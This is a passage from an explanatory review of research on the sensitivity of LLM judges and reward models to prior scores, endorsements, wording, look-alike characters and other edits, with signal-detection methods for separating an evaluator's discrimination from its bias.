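Suppose image A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and A wins this three-way tie on the size of its wins. A fourth image, D, then joins the set, beating A but losing to B and C. B and C now have two wins each and A has only one, so A no longer wins. Swap-Pair first removes any image if some rival beats both that image and everything it beats. C beats both D and A, the only image that D beats, so D drops out and A still wins.

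The method greatly reduced the judges' sensitivity to added images. In the test with fifty poor images, the excess over the noise control fell to at most 1.4 percentage points for all five judges. The method also chose better images, as measured by human ratings. When choosing among nine images, it achieved 38.0% of the possible gain, compared with 31.0% for separate scoring and 27.6% for showing all nine together. However, it needs more computation. Eight images take 56 prompts, compared with eight for separate scoring.

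### Earlier scores and other people's opinions

An evaluator's context may also include earlier verdicts. Tversky and Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune stop at a number, then estimate what share of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Their estimates averaged 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Psychologists call this pull towards a previously seen number "anchoring".

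In August 2026, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues looked for something similar in eight LLM judges (*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*). Each judge scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring rules. In another, it also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score. The researchers drew the previous score at random from below the pass mark.

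Seven of the eight judges scored texts lower on average when given this information. Claude-4.5-Sonnet's average score dropped by 0.71 points, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average score dropped by 0.41 points, about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and the share it passed fell by 14 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear change.

On one creative-writing text, GPT-4.1's average fell from 5.00 to 4.36 when it was shown a previous score, and it made almost no difference whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. Merely describing the text as a revision lowered the average to 4.80. GPT-4.1 seems to have reacted more to signs that an earlier version had failed than to the number, so the judges may not have been anchoring in Tversky and Kahneman's sense. On a summary, however, higher previous scores did lead to higher new ones.

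A second evaluation is most useful when it is independent of the first, although a judge could reasonably treat a low earlier score as evidence if nobody told it that the scores were random. Kapetanovic and colleagues demonstrated the value of independence with messages that a company's classifier had labelled wrongly. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the errors when it did not see the wrong label, but only 11.3% when the prompt included that label and a note that this was a revision.

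Telling the judge to ignore an earlier verdict worked on one task and failed on another. On messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, showing GPT-4.1 a false earlier label lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With a warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the false label was shown. On the summary, the score dropped by 0.43 without a warning and 0.46 with one, and asking for step-by-step analysis increased the drop to 0.63. Leaving the earlier verdict out of the prompt is more reliable.

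Endorsements can be just as influential. In November 2026, Agrawal and Mamidi tested Jev and two similar models, Clef Flash and Perplexity Decider (*Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*). They labelled one of two texts as the choice of 80% of previous readers and the other as the choice of 20%, then swapped the labels. The prompt described this feedback as separate from the texts and told the model to judge only the texts.

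When the researchers swapped the labels on pairs of jokes and other short texts, Perplexity Decider changed its choice 40.4% of the time, Jev 22.0% and Clef Flash 10.1%. Yet Perplexity Decider was the most consistent of the three when they repeated an identical request, changing its choice only 0.08% of the time. A developer who tested only repeatability would therefore have missed its sensitivity to labels.

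Authorship labels also affected how Clef Flash chose between summaries. On average, it gave a summary 32 percentage points more probability when that summary was labelled as human-written and the other as AI-written than when the labels were swapped.

Because the researchers assigned the endorsements regardless of quality, these experiments can't show whether real endorsements would help an evaluator. If 80% of readers really preferred a joke, that is good evidence that it is funny, and an evaluator meant to predict popularity should probably use it. An evaluator meant to check those readers' opinions should not see them, because its agreement could then be mistaken for independent confirmation.

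### Context that developers add on purpose

Some context may help a judge. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tried putting a reference response, with its score, in the prompt so that the judge would use the scale more consistently. The test had 1,753 questions with four responses each, and the judge had to give the correct response the highest score. These are the results for GPT-5.4:

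| Prompt | One score per response | Average of eight scores |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| With a poor response and its score | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| With one sentence on what to look for | 74.7% | 83.6% |

A good reference response raised accuracy to 72.4% with one score per response, and so did a reference from a different category of question. The references therefore seem to have made the judge's scoring more consistent without adding much information about the question. When the researchers averaged eight scores, which also reduces random variation, a reference improved accuracy very little. The sentence on what to look for, such as valid reasoning in mathematics, still helped because it specified which changes were relevant.

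Lail and Markham used the same reference for all four responses to a question. A reference that changed from one response to the next would bring back the problem of the previous score. Holding it constant makes it a condition of measurement, like viewing distance in a vision experiment.

A judge that compares every response with the same reference can still do badly if the reference is poorly chosen. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) studied judges of this kind. Depending on the judge, the correlation with human judgments was 0.18 to 0.31 higher with the most effective reference than with the least effective. As the title suggests, a middling response is a good choice. If the reference beats nearly every other response, the comparisons reveal little about which of those responses is better.

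### The wording of the question

A preference can depend on how the question is asked, even when the items and their order stay the same. Agrawal and Mamidi asked the three models which of two texts was worse and counted the other as preferred. For summaries, this lowered Clef Flash's agreement with human preferences by 23 percentage points. With pairs of chatbot responses, it chose the same response as both more and less helpful 68% of the time. Its choices evidently depended too little on whether it was asked for the better or the worse response.

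The number of levels on a rating scale also affects the ratings. Jev's humour ratings fell by 7.6% of the full range when a seven-level scale replaced a four-level one, although their order hardly changed. A developer who only ranks texts could ignore this shift, but one who rejects every text below a fixed score would reject more of them.

The human answers that developers use to train evaluators also depend on wording. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of short paths for a vehicle on a map. The vehicle lost a point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. One path might pick up a coin but wander away from the goal, while the other might head straight for the goal.

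The researchers asked one group which path they preferred, a second which path had better immediate outcomes, and a third which path reflected better decision-making. All the participants had learned the same scoring rules. When asked about immediate outcomes, people relied slightly more on the points collected within the path, and this difference was statistically significant. Asking about decision-making had a smaller effect, which was not significant. Each group had only nine people, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

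When the researchers trained reward functions on the answers, the two specific questions led to near-optimal driving more often than the general one, provided that the training method assumed the kind of judgment the question asked for. Developers can therefore word questions to get the judgments they need, but they have to check that the wording works. In a follow-up with tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider where the vehicle ended up, but the only significant shift was towards judging how good the decisions had been.

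## Edits that a text evaluator should ignore or notice

A developer can test an image metric with one degree of rotation, then two, then four. Text has no single scale like this. The missing comma in the ferry reply and the wrong departure time change the same number of characters. A measure of similarity in meaning would probably not separate them well either, because two sentences about the same boat are close in meaning even if they give different departure times.

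Most edits to a text are also visible to anyone who has both versions. A reader comparing "harbour" with "seafront" can see that the words differ, so detection thresholds are less useful for text than for images. The evaluator usually has to judge whether a visible edit makes the reply better or worse. People who read only one version can miss errors, as in the Moses illusion, but the evaluator should catch those errors.

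### Look-alike letters

The least visible edits replace a character with a lookalike that has a different number in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. For example, the Latin "e" and the Cyrillic "е" look the same in most fonts. A language model receives the numbers, not the shapes, so changing one letter of a familiar word to its Cyrillic lookalike gives the model an unfamiliar string.

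Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tried this on reward models. They started from RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response, and counted how often a model ranked the better one higher. Guessing gives 50%. These are the results for four of the ten models:

| Reward model | Original text | Look-alike letters | Neighbouring letters swapped |
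|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 90% | 51% | 80% |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 75% | 55% | 80% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 83% | 63% | 66% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B | 92% | 59% | 88% |

Look-alike characters did more damage than swapped letters in all four, and usually far more, although any reader can see a swapped letter. Wu and colleagues state that people cannot tell look-alikes apart. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and it could depend on the font.

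A developer can make the evaluator exactly invariant to look-alike letters by converting them to ordinary letters before scoring. This is safe for English prose. But a Cyrillic letter in a web address can lead to a different site, and one in a line of code can stop the program from running. An evaluator that checks links or code should respond to the substitution even though no reader would see it.

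### What a misspelling costs a reader

Researchers have measured how misspellings affect reading. A message that spread online in 2003 claimed that the order of letters in a word hardly matters to readers. Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, had thirty students read eighty sentences while a camera tracked their eyes. In the altered sentences, about 40% of the words had two neighbouring letters swapped.

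| Position of the swap | Example | Words per minute | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | problem | 255 | |
| Inside the word | probelm | 227 | 11% |
| At the end | problme | 189 | 26% |
| At the start | rpoblem | 163 | 36% |

The students answered questions about the sentences with high accuracy, although half reported a few words they had not understood. Replacing letters disrupts reading much more than swapping them. In an experiment Rayner and Kaiser published in 1975, reading time doubled when similar-looking letters replaced those inside a word ("pncblem") and quadrupled when dissimilar ones replaced the first letters ("fyoblem").

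Readers don't always notice what is slowing them down. According to a page by a researcher at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, people are often unaware of swapped letters inside words. The page also explains that the online message was so easy to read because its words were only lightly scrambled. "Cragdimbe Utinsivery" also keeps the first and last letters of each word in place, but it is much harder to read.

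People's tolerance of misspellings therefore depends on whether the experiment measures if they notice the errors, how fast they read or how well they understand the text. An evaluator could reasonably tolerate a few swapped characters inside words when it checks whether a reply is understandable, but it should not when it checks whether a letter is ready to send to a customer.

Wu and colleagues cite earlier work for the view that people are robust to misspellings of this kind. People do still understand the text, but they read it more slowly. In Wu and colleagues' own tests, each model in the table above had almost the same accuracy when letters were swapped in half of the words as when a letter was replaced in 30% of them. Since the swaps affected more words, a single swap probably did less harm than a single replacement, which at least matches the order found in people.

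### Why reWordBench tests rankings

A reply full of misspellings is worse than a clean one, so it is not an error for a reward model to score it lower. Wu and colleagues had the same difficulty with milder edits. Putting a response in quotation marks doesn't change its meaning, but a reader could fairly consider it worse style. So they applied most edits to both responses in a pair and checked only whether the better one still ranked higher, much as Ghildyal and Liu did with shifted images. This test assumes that an edit harms both responses equally, which is less certain when one is ten times as long as the other.

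The benchmark has 28 transformations. Some follow a fixed template, such as adding spaces around punctuation or appending "and true is true" several times. Others imitate ordinary noise with typing errors, automatic paraphrases, or text converted to speech and back. The rest target mathematics, code or safety. Of the seven models that output a numerical score, the one most accurate on the original items was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 transformations.

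The mathematics test exposed a flaw in RewardBench. Every correct solution put its final answer in a box, using a typesetting command, and every wrong solution put it under the heading "Answer". A reward model could therefore score well by favoring boxed answers. When the researchers swapped the two formats without changing the reasoning, the accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B fell from above 95% to 73%. InternLM2-20B-Reward stayed at about 95%, so not every model relied on this shortcut.

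Putting a box around a number does not make it right, so no human experiment is needed to decide that an evaluator should ignore the box. Many of the benchmark's other invariances are stipulated in the same way, and a few have nothing to do with human tolerance. For example, one transformation encodes the prompt in a cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places through the alphabet, so most people would have to decode the question before they could judge an answer.

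Other edits are assumed to preserve meaning but sometimes change it. In the benchmark's example of converting text to speech and back, "Dolphin and shark" becomes "Dolphin in Shark". Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such edits may not preserve meaning perfectly. For some edits, they required a similarity score of at least 0.7 from a language model, and they made small manual checks of the paraphrases. They did not ask people to rank the edited pairs. When a model's accuracy drops after an automatic rewrite, part of the drop may therefore come from the model responding correctly to a change in meaning.

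### Training a reward model on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give similar scores to a response y and an automatic paraphrase ỹ. If s is the human score for the original and r is the model's score, training minimizes the average of

(r(y) − s)² + α(r(y) − r(ỹ))².

The first term penalises inaccurate scores, and the second penalises different scores for the two versions. The researchers set α to 10. If the human score is 3 and the model gives the original 3.2 and the paraphrase 2.8, the loss is 0.04 + 10 × 0.16 = 1.64. If the model gave both 3.5, the loss would be 0.25. Training therefore favours a consistent error of 0.5 over two opposite errors of 0.2.

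Consistency improved on all four parts of the benchmark, at some cost in accuracy:

| Part of RewardBench | Standard model, original items | Standard model, transformed items | Regularised model, original items | Regularised model, transformed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
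| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

On Chat Hard, where the responses differ in subtle ways, the drop in accuracy between original and transformed items shrank from 16.6 points to 8.7. But more than half of that improvement came from a 4.2-point fall in accuracy on the original items, while accuracy on the transformed ones rose by 3.6 points. On Safety, the drop shrank even though the regularised model was less accurate on both versions, so a developer who looked only at the drop would mistake a worse model for a better one.

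Surprisingly, the training only reduced the drop under paraphrasing itself from 6.6 points to 6.4 on Chat Hard. Nearly all of the gain came from other kinds of edit.

Wu and colleagues argue that shortcuts such as the boxed answers inflate accuracy on the original items, so losing some of that accuracy may not matter much. But some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning slightly, and training on them may have taught the model to ignore real differences. The results fit both explanations, and distinguishing between them would require asking people which paraphrases were as good as their originals.

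The regularised model was also better at picking the best of 64 responses, and its choices won up to 59% of comparisons with the standard model's. Llama-3-70B-Instruct judged those comparisons and had also written the paraphrases, so this is weak evidence about what people would prefer.

### Rewording the goal or the instruction

An evaluator of a robot's work receives a description of the goal and a recording of the attempt. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) kept the recording fixed, reworded the goal, and had models that accept both images and text rate progress from 1 to 5. In one case, a recording got a 1 when the goal was "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and a 5 when it was "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

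The researchers counted the recordings that received a failing score (1 or 2) under one wording and a passing score (4 or 5) under another. The figure for GPT-5.1 was 15% when the rewording replaced individual words, 20% when it changed the sentence structure, and 30% when it turned an action into a goal state or the reverse. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reached 61% on the last kind. Two smaller models trained specifically to score robot recordings stayed between 3% and 11%. All the general models tested now have successors.

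Each recording had about nine wordings, so even an occasional error could make its verdicts contradict each other. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's verdict on the original instruction changed for 26% of individual goal-state rewordings, which is still far too many for a robot that learns from the verdicts.

Jeung and colleagues did more than Wu and colleagues to check that their rewordings were equivalent. Three language models removed any that seemed to change the meaning, and two people then reviewed a sample of 210. The models caught 24 of the 25 rewordings that a reviewer flagged, and removed 17 that neither reviewer flagged. People have therefore confirmed most of the invariance for this task.

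Stable scores can still be wrong. When individual words changed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave contradictory scores on 5% of recordings and Gemini 3 Flash on 27%. Yet Claude's scores differed from the human progress labels by an average of 1.0 points, compared with 0.7 for Gemini's.

Rewording an instruction reduces an LLM judge's consistency more for some kinds of answer than for others. In *JudgeSense*, rewording lowered agreement, beyond the judges' ordinary inconsistency, by 18 percentage points when they rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, by about 6 points when they judged whether a statement was true, and by 3 to 5 points when they chose between two texts. A move from 3 to 4 counts as complete disagreement in this test, but coherence remained the worst task even when the researchers reduced the scale to two levels. No independent reviewer had checked that the two instructions in each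 of the forty pairs asked for the same judgment. "Factually correct" and "accurate" are close enough in meaning, but two descriptions of coherence could set slightly different standards.

The sensitivity of a reward model can also guide its training. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, took the preferred response in each training pair and altered surface features such as formatting or tone. They then measured how far the edit changed the reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses. If s is the average change, plus an extra penalty when the order flips, the pair's weight in training is

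w = max(0.1, 1 − s).

A pair whose gap falls from 1.2 to 0.9 keeps a weight of 0.7. If the gap falls to −0.1, the model was relying on the surface feature to get the pair right, and the weight drops to 0.1.

This weighting raised the accuracy of a reward model built on Qwen3-4B from 41.3% to 50.0% on the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, with almost no change on easy items. The weights have to be updated as the model learns. When Liu and colleagues computed them only once, before training, accuracy on the hard items fell to 38.5%.

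This method constrains the model less than paraphrase regularisation, because it never forces two versions to have the same score. If readers care about one of the edited features, the model loses some useful training data but isn't directly taught to ignore that feature. However, the edits came from rules that the researchers wrote, with automatic checks, and the researchers did not measure how people respond to the edits.

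### Asking people to judge the edited pairs

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge answers that varied in five features language models tend to overuse: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they prepared 100 questions, each with two answers that differed mainly in that feature.

A rewrite can make unintended changes, such as tidying the grammar. To reduce this problem, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites, so that both carried the side effects of rewriting.

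Three people judged each pair and could declare a tie. The researchers recruited online participants to judge four of the features. They judged vagueness themselves because those questions were about research on language processing, which they had the expertise to assess, but they also knew the purpose of the study.

The study has two main measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which an evaluator prefers the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share in which its choice conflicts with the human majority:

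miscalibration = (1/N) Σᵢ |mᵢ − hᵢ|.

Here mᵢ is 1 if the model prefers the version with more of the feature in pair i and 0 if it doesn't, and hᵢ records the human majority in the same way. Suppose people prefer the flattering answer in the first five of ten pairs and a model prefers it in the last five. Both have a skew of 50%, but miscalibration is 100% because they disagree on every pair. A model can therefore match people's overall rate and still be miscalibrated. Miscalibration is always at least as large as the difference in skew between the model and people.

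The four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference data, opposed the human majority in 39.4% of cases. They preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. On jargon and on vagueness, the models opposed the majority more than half the time, which is worse than choosing at random. A rule that always picked the plainer answer in the jargon pairs would have opposed the majority only about 21% of the time.

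LLM judges differed most from people on length and vagueness, but they also had a much stronger preference for flattery. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced, preferred the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

The human votes were less decisive than the word "majority" suggests. From the agreement rates that Bharadwaj and colleagues report, we can work out that all three people agreed on 56 of the 98 vagueness pairs that had a clear majority. For flattery they agreed on 19 of 85, and for length on 14 of 89. Three people who picked an answer at random would agree a quarter of the time, so the votes on flattery and length look no more consistent than coin tosses. (The comparison is rough, because some dissenting votes may have been ties.)

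Noisy votes limit how well any evaluator could do. If 60% of all readers prefer one version, a panel of three will favour the other 35% of the time, so an evaluator that always chose what most readers prefer would have a miscalibration of 35%. The reward models' miscalibration of 40.6% for flattery may not be far above the best possible. The LLM judges' skew is harder to excuse, because if readers have no consistent preference for flattery, a judge shouldn't have one either.

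### Where the preferences come from, and a partial fix

Some of the reward models' preferences appear in their training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response was formatted as a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A model that learned these patterns too strongly would favour jargon even where it makes an answer worse. Across the edited pairs, the amount of a feature correlated on average at 0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

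To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature. They had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected response, then trained the reward models further to prefer the other one. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The results varied considerably by feature:

| Feature | Change in miscalibration (percentage points) | 95% interval |
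|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| List formatting | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly different from zero. The slight rise for lists occurred because reward models and people had already favoured lists at about the same high rate, but the new examples still put every added list in the rejected response. The reward models had also favoured flattery less than people did, and the training widened that gap. A developer who had first compared the models' skews with people's could have left lists and flattery out of the training.

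### How serious an error is

An evaluator needs to respond to a relevant change in the right direction and by the right amount. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, compared errors made by equally small edits to the text. They changed one character in Chinese descriptions of photographs, so that each description gave the wrong age, gender, type of clothing or colour of clothing. Twenty-five students rated each faulty description from 0 to 100, alongside either the photograph or a correct description, and GPT-4o rated the same items. The averages below come from the researchers' statistical model.

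| Error | People, with photo | GPT-4o, with photo | People, with correct text | GPT-4o, with correct text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of clothing | 53 | 59 | 59 | 87 |
| Age | 53 | 46 | 51 | 78 |
| Colour | 33 | 48 | 38 | 79 |
| Gender | 25 | 37 | 26 | 70 |

People's ratings of single-character edits ranged from 25 to 59, so the number of changed characters is almost no guide to severity. GPT-4o was much more lenient when it had only text. Uniform leniency would not affect rankings, but GPT-4o also treated a wrong colour as no worse than a wrong age, while people judged the wrong colour to be far worse. Another model, Doubao, ranked the errors in roughly the same order as people did, but separated them less clearly.

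People do not rank errors in a fixed order of severity. In a 2020 study by van Miltenburg and colleagues, participants who saw the photograph and the correct description together judged colour errors to be the worst, followed by errors in gender, clothing type and age. A developer who uses severity ratings to set an evaluator's minimum response to each error should collect them under the conditions in which people will use the evaluator.

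When ordinary readers lack the knowledge to judge, experts can define which edits an evaluator should notice and which it should ignore. In *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*, Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026) drew on specialists who had reviewed translations of 150 passages. They defined eight kinds of error that would mislead a scholar, such as turning a duke into a king, and three harmless variations, such as adding Chinese characters after a name. They then tested translation metrics on 1,031 faulty versions and 334 harmless ones.

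Nearly all the metrics tolerated the harmless variations, but none reliably detected a wrong tense or a wrong title. These results need careful interpretation because the researchers standardized each metric's score changes, which normally means subtracting the average change. A negative result would then mean that the score dropped less than average, not that the metric scored the faulty version higher.

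Comparing kinds of edit within one metric avoids this problem. For COMET, a network trained on human ratings of translations, the standardized change was −0.45 for a wrong tense, −0.50 for a wrong title and −0.49 for the harmless characters added after a name as a useful annotation. COMET evidently responded about as weakly to the wrong title as to the annotation, so its weak response to the annotation is not evidence that it distinguishes errors from harmless edits.

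### Score gaps between translation systems

The closest thing to a psychometric function for a text metric comes from translation research. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, asked how far apart two translation systems must score before people see a difference in quality. They had human evaluations for 6,530 pairs of systems. They sorted the pairs by the gap in a metric's score, took 300 pairs with similar gaps at a time, and counted how often the metric and the people put the two systems in the same order. They then fitted the curve

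f(x) = φ₁ / (1 + exp(−φ₂x)),

where x is the gap, φ₁ is the highest agreement the metric can reach and φ₂ controls how fast it gets there.

A gap of 1.79 points on BLEU, an older metric that counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, corresponds to 75% agreement. On COMET-22, a gap of 0.45 is enough. A gap of 0.94 on COMET-22 corresponds to 90% agreement, which BLEU doesn't reach at any gap. Developers can use these figures to compare gaps on different metrics, which otherwise have no common unit.

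The curve resembles a psychometric function, but its horizontal axis is the metric's own score rather than the size of an edit. Low agreement can mean that people barely see a difference, or that they see one clearly and the metric scores it in the wrong direction. BLEU's ceiling must come largely from the second cause, since people don't become worse at telling systems apart when BLEU scores differ widely.

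The formula also lacks a guess rate. At a gap of zero it gives φ₁/2, which is below the 50% expected by chance, and the fitted curve for BLEU reaches 50% only at a gap of 0.27. A curve that started at 50%, like the one used for forced-choice experiments, would suit small gaps better. Kocmi and colleagues call their choice of curve arbitrary.

Context also affects how well a difference in BLEU score predicts human judgment. A lead of 2 BLEU points matches human judgment about 90% of the time when one system is an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time when different teams built them. Both figures are for whole systems, averaged over many sentences, so they don't provide a threshold for a single edit to a single reply.

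### What one size of edit leaves out

The pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* give only one point for each feature, whereas a psychometric function gives a curve showing how people's responses change with the size of the edit. The position of that point is also uncertain, because GPT-4o was told to make the answer longer and change nothing else, but not how much longer to make it. If people reject a reply that has doubled in length, a developer still doesn't know whether they would mind an extra 10%, and so can't tell how much added length the evaluator should ignore.

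Preference may also change direction as an edit grows. Suppose we add friendly sentences to a plain reply and ask readers which version they prefer, with these invented results:

| Friendly sentences added | Readers who prefer the friendlier reply |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62% |
| 2 | 55% |
| 4 | 35% |
| 8 | 10% |

A study that added one friendly sentence to a reply would find that people like friendliness, while a study that added four would find that they dislike it. An evaluator trained on either result would learn a rule that is wrong for some replies. The developer would need to fit a curve with a peak, because an ordinary S-shaped curve only rises or only falls.

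Taking a majority also discards the strength of the preference. A 2-to-1 split counts the same as a unanimous vote, although under the Bradley-Terry model a 67% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.7 and a 95% preference to a gap of 2.9. As with the blunt and polite ferry replies, a preference near 50% does not show that readers failed to notice the feature. Asking a second group which reply is more flattering would measure detection of flattery separately.

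A fuller experiment need not be much larger. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three judgments on each of 500 pairs, or 1,500 in all. The same number would cover five sizes of edit for each of the five features, with 60 judgments per combination and a standard error of at most 6.5 percentage points. The hard part would be writing the graded versions, which would resemble the sets of answers of graded quality that researchers use to test LLM judges, and checking that readers put them in the intended order.

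## Separating an evaluator's ability to discriminate from its readiness to choose

Suppose readers and an LLM judge compare the same edited replies, and the judge reports a difference more often. The judge may detect differences that the readers miss, or it may report a difference whatever it is shown. Signal detection theory, developed in the 1950s to study tasks such as spotting faint radar blips, lets us distinguish between these explanations.

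### Hits and false alarms

The method needs identical pairs mixed in with the changed ones. The hit rate, H, is the share of changed pairs that an observer calls different. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of identical pairs that the observer calls different.

The theory assumes that every pair gives the observer some amount of evidence for a difference, which varies from trial to trial along a bell curve. Changed pairs give more evidence on average. The observer says "different" whenever the evidence exceeds the observer's criterion. If the two bell curves have the same spread, then

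d′ = z(H) − z(F), c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2.

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the two curves. The criterion, c, is the observer's threshold for reporting a difference, measured from the midpoint between the curves. An observer with a positive c needs more evidence to report a difference than one with a negative c.

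Here is an invented case in which half of the pairs contain a change:

| | H | F | d′ | c | Says "different" | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0 | 50% | 80% |
| Judge | 0.98 | 0.70 | 1.53 | −1.29 | 84% | 64% |

The judge discriminates almost as well as people do but is far readier to report a difference. Its results on changed pairs alone therefore make it look much sharper than people, while its overall accuracy makes it look much worse. With its criterion moved to the midpoint, it would have 78% hits and 22% false alarms.

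Accuracy also depends on what share of the pairs contain a change. If 90% did, the judge would be right 91% of the time and people still only 80%. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which tests how a model assesses damage to buildings, similarly warns that when a benchmark contains many severe cases, a model that readily reports severe damage can gain accuracy without discriminating any better.

Real judges can also make errors mostly in one direction. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten points. Only 4.7% of its verdicts were wrong, and nearly all of those credited points that were absent. It accepted 10.4% of absent points and rejected 0.1% of present ones, which gives a d′ of about 4.3 and a c of about −0.9. This judge discriminates very well but is too lenient, adding almost half a point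 to the average answer's score. Zhu could detect the leniency only because the correct verdicts were known. KR-20, a reliability statistic that needs no correct labels, was almost the same for the judge's verdicts (0.522) as for the error-free ones (0.523).

If an observer never raises a false alarm, z(F) is infinite. The usual remedy is a log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total, so that 0 false alarms in 100 pairs becomes 0.5 in 101. The formulas also assume that the two curves have equal spread, which can be wrong. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, measured how well three language models' confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. In all 42 conditions, the evidence varied more for right answers than for wrong ones. When the spreads differ, the d′ calculated from a single pair of rates changes with the criterion, even if the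 observer's ability stays the same. A researcher who collects graded confidence instead of yes-or-no answers can plot H against F across many criteria and use the area under that curve to measure ability.

### Judges that compare an answer with itself

A camera sensor gives a weak signal even in complete darkness, which engineers call dark current. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) borrowed the term in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* to describe a judge that picks a winner when neither option is better. They have since revised the study under a new title, with more experiments and a more cautious conclusion. The results here come from the revision.

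The judges could choose either answer or declare a tie. In the dark-current test, both answers were identical: 40 calls used ordinary text, 40 used empty answers and 40 used answers containing only spaces. Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie on all 40 ordinary pairs and chose a winner on all 80 blank ones. Pooling these results would give a false-preference rate of 67%, which hides the difference between 0% on ordinary text and 100% on blank answers. The 80 blank calls repeated just two prompts, so they show that the judge mishandles missing answers but not how common such faults are.

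Usami and colleagues then used 60 pairs of answers that differed in wording but met the same requirements, and showed each pair in both orders. A judge that picks the same answer both times is responding to something in the text, while one that picks the same position both times is responding to position. Llama-3.1-8B's choices followed position in 58 of the 60 pairs. Showing each pair in only one order could have made this look like a strong preference for certain wording.

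To measure discrimination, the researchers built a series of answers for each of ten tasks. Each task had five requirements, and each answer in the series met all the requirements the previous one did, plus one more. The later answer in any pair was therefore better by construction, meeting one to five more requirements than the earlier one.

### What a stricter prompt changed

With its original prompt, Qwen2.5-32B chose a winner in 25.8% of comparisons between equally good answers. A prompt that allowed a winner only when the difference was clear reduced this to zero. The stricter prompt also reduced correct choices from 94% to 50% when the better answer met just one more requirement, because the model declared ties instead. It still easily detected differences of five requirements.

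Although this looks like a pure change of criterion, the revised study withdraws its original conclusion that prompting moves the criterion and not the resolution. The researchers found no clear change in discrimination, but showing that it stayed the same takes an equivalence test, in which the data must rule out every change larger than a stated margin. They compared only two prompts and tried the stricter one on only two of the five gap sizes.

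The data are compatible with better, worse or unchanged discrimination under the stricter prompt. If we count a correct choice as a hit and any preference between equal answers as a false alarm, d′ was roughly 2.2 under the original prompt and 2.6 under the stricter one. The second figure uses the log-linear correction because the judge made no false alarms in its 120 comparisons. With three false alarms, it would have been 1.9.

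Showing that a prompt doesn't change discrimination would take a lot of data. *FearCaut-Qwen* counts a change in d′ of up to 0.10 as no change. For an observer with 80% hits and 20% false alarms, showing that d′ differs by less than that between two prompts would take at least 2,200 changed pairs and 2,200 identical pairs per prompt, assuming independent answers.

Later experiments by Usami and colleagues give another reason for caution. They compared a neutral prompt with a strict one on 102 pairs of answers from the benchmark RewardBench 2, showing the judge each pair in both orders, and counted how often it chose the answer the benchmark labels as better.

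| Judge and prompt | Correct | Tie | Wrong | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 168 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 120 | 67 | 16 | 1 |
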